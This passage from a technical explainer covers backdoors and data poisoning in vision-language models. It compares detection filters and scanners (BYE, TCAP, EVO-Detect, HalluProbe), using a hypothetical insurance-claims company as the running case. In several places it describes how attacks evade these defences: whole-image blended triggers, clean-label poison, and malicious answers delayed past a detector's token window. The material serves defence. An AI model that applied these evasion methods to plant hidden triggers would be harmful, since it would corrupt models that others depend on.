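Here tᵢ is the list of features for the text of example i, N(i) is the set of examples with the most similar pictures, and k is the number of examples in that set, here ten. A low score means that the text of example i is quite different from the texts of those examples. A Shadowcast picture whose features resemble an engine light and whose text describes a fuel light should score low. A developer can calculate the score before any training because it requires only public encoders. Other measures start from similar texts and compare the pictures, or count phrases that recur across the dataset.

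Removing most of the poison doesn't always stop an attack. TraceGuard removed 91% of ToxicTextCLIP's poison, yet the attack still succeeded 94.0% of the time after training, compared with 93.1% without the filter. In a separate test of the same attack, removing only the examples that TraceGuard detected left a success rate of 79%, while removing all the poison cut it to 1.6%. This is unsurprising if the number of poisoned examples matters most, because a filter that removes 90% of 500 poisoned examples leaves 50, which was enough for several of the attacks on fine-tuning.

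TraceGuard can also miss small amounts of poison. It failed against one attack, BadCLIP++, at all four poisoning rates tested below 5%. It always removes some examples, even from clean datasets, where it discarded 5–10%, or 20% when the data came from several sources, so a developer can't tell from the number of removals whether anyone attacked the dataset. Rare but legitimate examples are among the most likely to look unusual, so the claims company might lose some of the violin photographs it set out to collect.

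CBV, the clean-label backdoor, looks less alarming in Li and colleagues' comparison. It succeeded in more than 80% of its original tests but scored only 4.4% in theirs, before any filtering. The setups presumably differed, but an attacker who can't choose the victim's setup would have the same problem.

### Can a developer clean the pictures instead?

Removing duplicates and compressing pictures stop some attacks, but not Shadowcast, which uses different photographs and survived compression on most of its tasks.

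Stronger treatments damage clean pictures too. SampDetox adds noise to each picture, then uses an image generator to restore it. Liu, Fang and Cong (2026), in *TCAP*, tested it on InternVL2.5 against a backdoor triggered by a faint picture blended over the whole image. The attack's success rate fell only from 94% to 85%, while accuracy on ordinary science questions fell from 97% to 75%. A treatment that removes fine patterns would probably remove hairline cracks as well, which makes it particularly unsuitable for the claims company.

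### Using the poisoned model to find the poison

A developer can also fine-tune on the suspect data and then examine how the resulting model responds to each training example. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, designed such a method for VLMs and called it Believe Your Eyes, or BYE. It uses *attention*, the set of weights that determine how much each part of the input influences the next word:

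1. Fine-tune the VLM on the whole dataset, including any poison.
2. Give the model each training picture and question again, and record how much attention each patch of the picture receives as the answer begins.
3. Calculate how widely that attention is spread in each layer of the model.
4. Select the layers in which the examples fall into two clearly separate groups, average the results over those layers, and remove the examples with unusually concentrated attention.
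5. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on the remaining data.

The measure of spread is entropy:

H = −Σ_t a_t log a_t

where a_t is the share of the attention that patch t receives. LLaVA-1.5 divides a picture into 576 patches. If all of them receive equal attention, H is log 576, or about 6.4. If four patches in one corner receive all of it, H is log 4, or about 1.4. A model that has learned to react to a small trigger tends to concentrate on it and neglect the rest of the picture.

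Rong and colleagues put a small black square in the centre of 10% of the training pictures and replaced the answers with "Backdoor Attack!". The table gives results before and after cleaning. The ordinary score is a standard measure of quality for captions and the percentage of correct answers for everything else.

| Task | LLaVA-1.5: attack success | LLaVA-1.5: ordinary score | InternVL2.5: attack success | InternVL2.5: ordinary score |
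|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 97.3% → 0.1% | 91.7 → 89.6 | 97.1% → 9.0% | 91.5 → 92.1 |
| Questions about diagrams | 87.9% → 0.0% | 80.5 → 83.4 | 92.1% → 6.9% | 90.0 → 90.0 |
| Captions of everyday photographs | 82.8% → 1.4% | 71.0 → 70.6 | 76.6% → 12.4% | 48.6 → 47.2 |
| Questions about satellite pictures | 99.9% → 0.0% | 72.0 → 72.8 | 99.8% → 7.2% | 65.2 → 66.1 |

Discarding a random fifth of the data made almost no difference, so BYE's success came from choosing the right examples. In the caption test on LLaVA, BYE missed about 200 of the 1,000 poisoned pictures, but the attack still almost disappeared. This fits *BackdoorVLM*, where 200 examples were too few to teach a model to respond to a small patch. BYE also worked when an attacker scattered several patches across each picture to spread out the model's attention, leaving the attack with a success rate of 1.2%.

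### Attacks that defeat it

BYE fails when the trigger covers the whole picture, because nothing then draws the model's attention to one spot. On LLaVA-NeXT, a later LLaVA model, Liu and colleagues found that a blended trigger could spread attention more widely than usual. BYE then discarded clean examples and kept poisoned ones. After retraining, the model answered none of the ordinary science questions correctly, and the backdoor worked every time.

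BYE was less reliable on newer models, even with patches. On Qwen3-VL, it flagged nearly all the poisoned examples, but only 15% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. At a poisoning rate of 10%, removing every flagged example would discard about two thirds of the dataset.

Liu and colleagues proposed a replacement, TCAP, which measures how the model divides its attention among the picture, the user's question and the fixed system instructions. A trigger upsets this balance in a few of the model's attention components, whatever the trigger looks like. Against the blended trigger, TCAP cut the attack's success rate to under 7% in 14 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, and to 16% in the other. It also worked against a trigger word, but less well against a trigger based on sentence structure, which still succeeded 24% of the time on one model.

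The newest of these filters, EVO-Detect, follows the first five tokens of the answer instead of only the first. It also removes the picture, then the question, and measures how much the model's predictions change. *Beyond Static Cues* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested it on patches, whole-image patterns, text triggers and triggers that work only when a picture and a phrase appear together. The average attack success rate was 98.7% without a filter, 76.2% after BYE, 44.4% after TCAP and 3.3% after EVO-Detect.

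An attacker can evade the five-token window by planting an answer that begins normally. When the malicious part started seven tokens late, a backdoor with a combined trigger still worked in 43% of tests after filtering. Extending the window to twelve tokens reduced this to 3%, though an attacker could presumably delay the malicious part further.

Each paper reports that its own method works best, and the results for older methods don't agree. In tests on science questions with InternVL2.5 and a patch trigger, the attack still succeeded 9% of the time after BYE was applied in Rong and colleagues' paper, but 84% of the time in Huang and colleagues'. With a blended trigger on the same model, the attack success rate after TCAP was 0.2% in TCAP's own paper and 41% in Huang and colleagues'. Differences in triggers and training settings may explain these gaps, but a developer can't assume that a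 published figure will hold for their own data.

BYE and TCAP were mostly tested with 10% poison. Fifty poisoned examples in the claims company's 4,000 would be only 1.25%, and Liu and colleagues note that scarce poison is harder to distinguish as a separate group. All three papers also tested backdoors with false answers, but Shadowcast has no trigger to attract the model's attention, so there is little reason to expect these filters to catch it.

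### Testing a model without its training data

These filters don't help someone who downloads a finished VLM. An ordinary benchmark won't help much either, because its pictures don't contain the trigger. In Liu and colleagues' blended-trigger test, the poisoned InternVL2.5 answered 96.88% of science questions correctly and the cleaned one 96.93%. Yet the backdoor worked 94% of the time in the poisoned model and almost never in the cleaned one.

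A developer could instead try to reconstruct the trigger. Neural Cleanse, an older method for image classifiers, searches for the smallest change to a picture that makes the classifier choose a given label. If one label needs a much smaller change than the others, somebody may have planted a trigger for it. According to *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026), this approach is popular for vision models, while methods for language models are less mature. The search is harder on a VLM because it can produce any sentence, which leaves no short list of labels to try. The claims company's form allows only three decisions ("pay", "refuse" or "pass to staff"), so running one search for each might be feasible, although nobody appears to have tried this on such a form.

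A newer scanner tests behaviour instead. Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *HalluProbe*, start from the observation that training a model to write "dog" whenever a trigger appears also makes it slightly more inclined to write "dog" at other times. Normally the picture overrides that inclination. The scanner weakens the picture's influence by adding heavy noise, then chooses words by the score

ℓ(w) = (1 + λ) · ℓ_noisy(w) − λ · ℓ_clear(w)

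where ℓ_noisy(w) and ℓ_clear(w) are the model's scores for word w with the noisy and the clear picture, and λ sets the strength of the effect. Words that depend on the picture lose, and words that the model favours regardless of the picture gain. One backdoored model described a skier in mid-air as a dog in a blue jacket.

HalluProbe has the model describe 100 ordinary pictures twice, the second time with a setting that suppresses hallucinations, and keeps only the words that appear in the first description but not the second. A clean model makes varied mistakes, so no single word dominates those that remain. HalluProbe treats the model as suspect if the most common remaining word's share exceeds that of the second most common by more than 2.3 percentage points.

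Guo and colleagues planted six kinds of backdoor in InternVL2.5, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen3-VL, producing 72 models for each kind of backdoor. HalluProbe detected 94% of the models overall. When the trigger was a simple image patch, HalluProbe detected 71 of the 72 models and Neural Cleanse detected 70. When the trigger was a colour shift across the whole image, HalluProbe detected 61 and Neural Cleanse only 18.

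These results are good, but they cover only a narrow kind of attack, in which the planted behaviour always replaced one object with another, such as a person with a dog or a car with a truck. A backdoor that makes a model write "pay in full" may be harder to detect, since an unpoisoned claims model also tends to write those words. In one test, the scanner caught only half of the backdoored models when the researchers stopped the descriptions after 16 tokens instead of 64, so the claims company would need to ask the model for a full description rather than a completed form.

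The same team created CBV but didn't test HalluProbe on it or on any other clean-label backdoor. Clearing a model of image triggers wouldn't be enough either, because Wang and colleagues showed that a picture can set off a backdoor planted through text.

### Ten real cases among two thousand alarms

HalluProbe wrongly flagged 5 of 72 clean models, or about 7%. That sounds tolerable until someone scans a whole hub. Consider an illustrative example with a much better scanner, which wrongly flags only 1% of clean models and catches 90% of backdoored ones. Suppose a hub has 226,310 repositories, ten of which contain a learned backdoor. The scanner finds nine of the ten, but also raises about 2,263 false alarms. The chance that any particular alarm is real is

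9 / (9 + 2,263) ≈ 0.4%

or about one in 250. At HalluProbe's measured rate there would be more than 15,000 false alarms.

Someone would then have to investigate the alarms. A suspicious Python file is fairly easy to check, because an analyst can read it and see that it steals passwords. An alarm about learned behaviour is weak evidence until the analyst finds the trigger, which could be any object, colour or faint pattern. At half a day per alarm, 2,272 alarms would take one person about four and a half years, and some real cases might still look like false alarms afterwards.

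The absence of known learned backdoors in public VLMs is therefore weak evidence that none exist. No one appears to have scanned Hugging Face for learned image triggers, and anyone who did would get many alarms that they couldn't easily resolve. The public record would probably look as it does now whether the hub hosted ten backdoored VLMs or none, so this argument gives no reason to believe that such models are common.

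A company choosing a single model has an easier task, because it can respond to an alarm by choosing another model, without proving that the alarm is real. With a false-alarm rate of 7%, it would reject about one clean model in fourteen.

### What a small team can afford

The claims company should first check whatever came from outside the company. One employee can compare a few hundred violin photographs with their text in an afternoon. Software can then run an image-text similarity check and list phrases that recur suspiciously often, such as the same odd sentence under forty different pictures. Having someone review the flagged examples is better than deleting them automatically, since many will be legitimate photographs of rare items.

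The company could also run a filter such as EVO-Detect. Its code is public, and it takes about four seconds per example, so checking 4,000 examples would take less than five hours on one graphics card. Checking the 1.2 million examples in the Qwen team's instruction data would take about eight weeks on the same card. The company would also have to fine-tune twice and supply a small set of examples that it knows to be clean. Huang and colleagues used 64, and staff could pick a similar set from old claims that they photographed or checked themselves. The filter uses the model's attention, so the company would have to train on its own computer or use a service that provides the weights.

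HalluProbe also requires the weights, but it needs only 100 ordinary pictures and no training. It is a reasonable test for a downloaded model, along with the less demanding tests for adapters and a check of any code that comes with the files. Its threshold came from one model and one attack, so the company should run it on the official base model first and compare the downloaded model's result with that baseline.

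Combining a few cheap checks makes more sense than spending the whole budget on one. In their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues found that defences designed for one stage of a language model's development rarely stopped attacks at another. For VLMs, a clean-label example may pass every check on the data, and a backdoor may pass every test that doesn't contain its trigger. The company can limit the damage from both by having staff approve large payments and a random selection of small ones, whatever the model decides.
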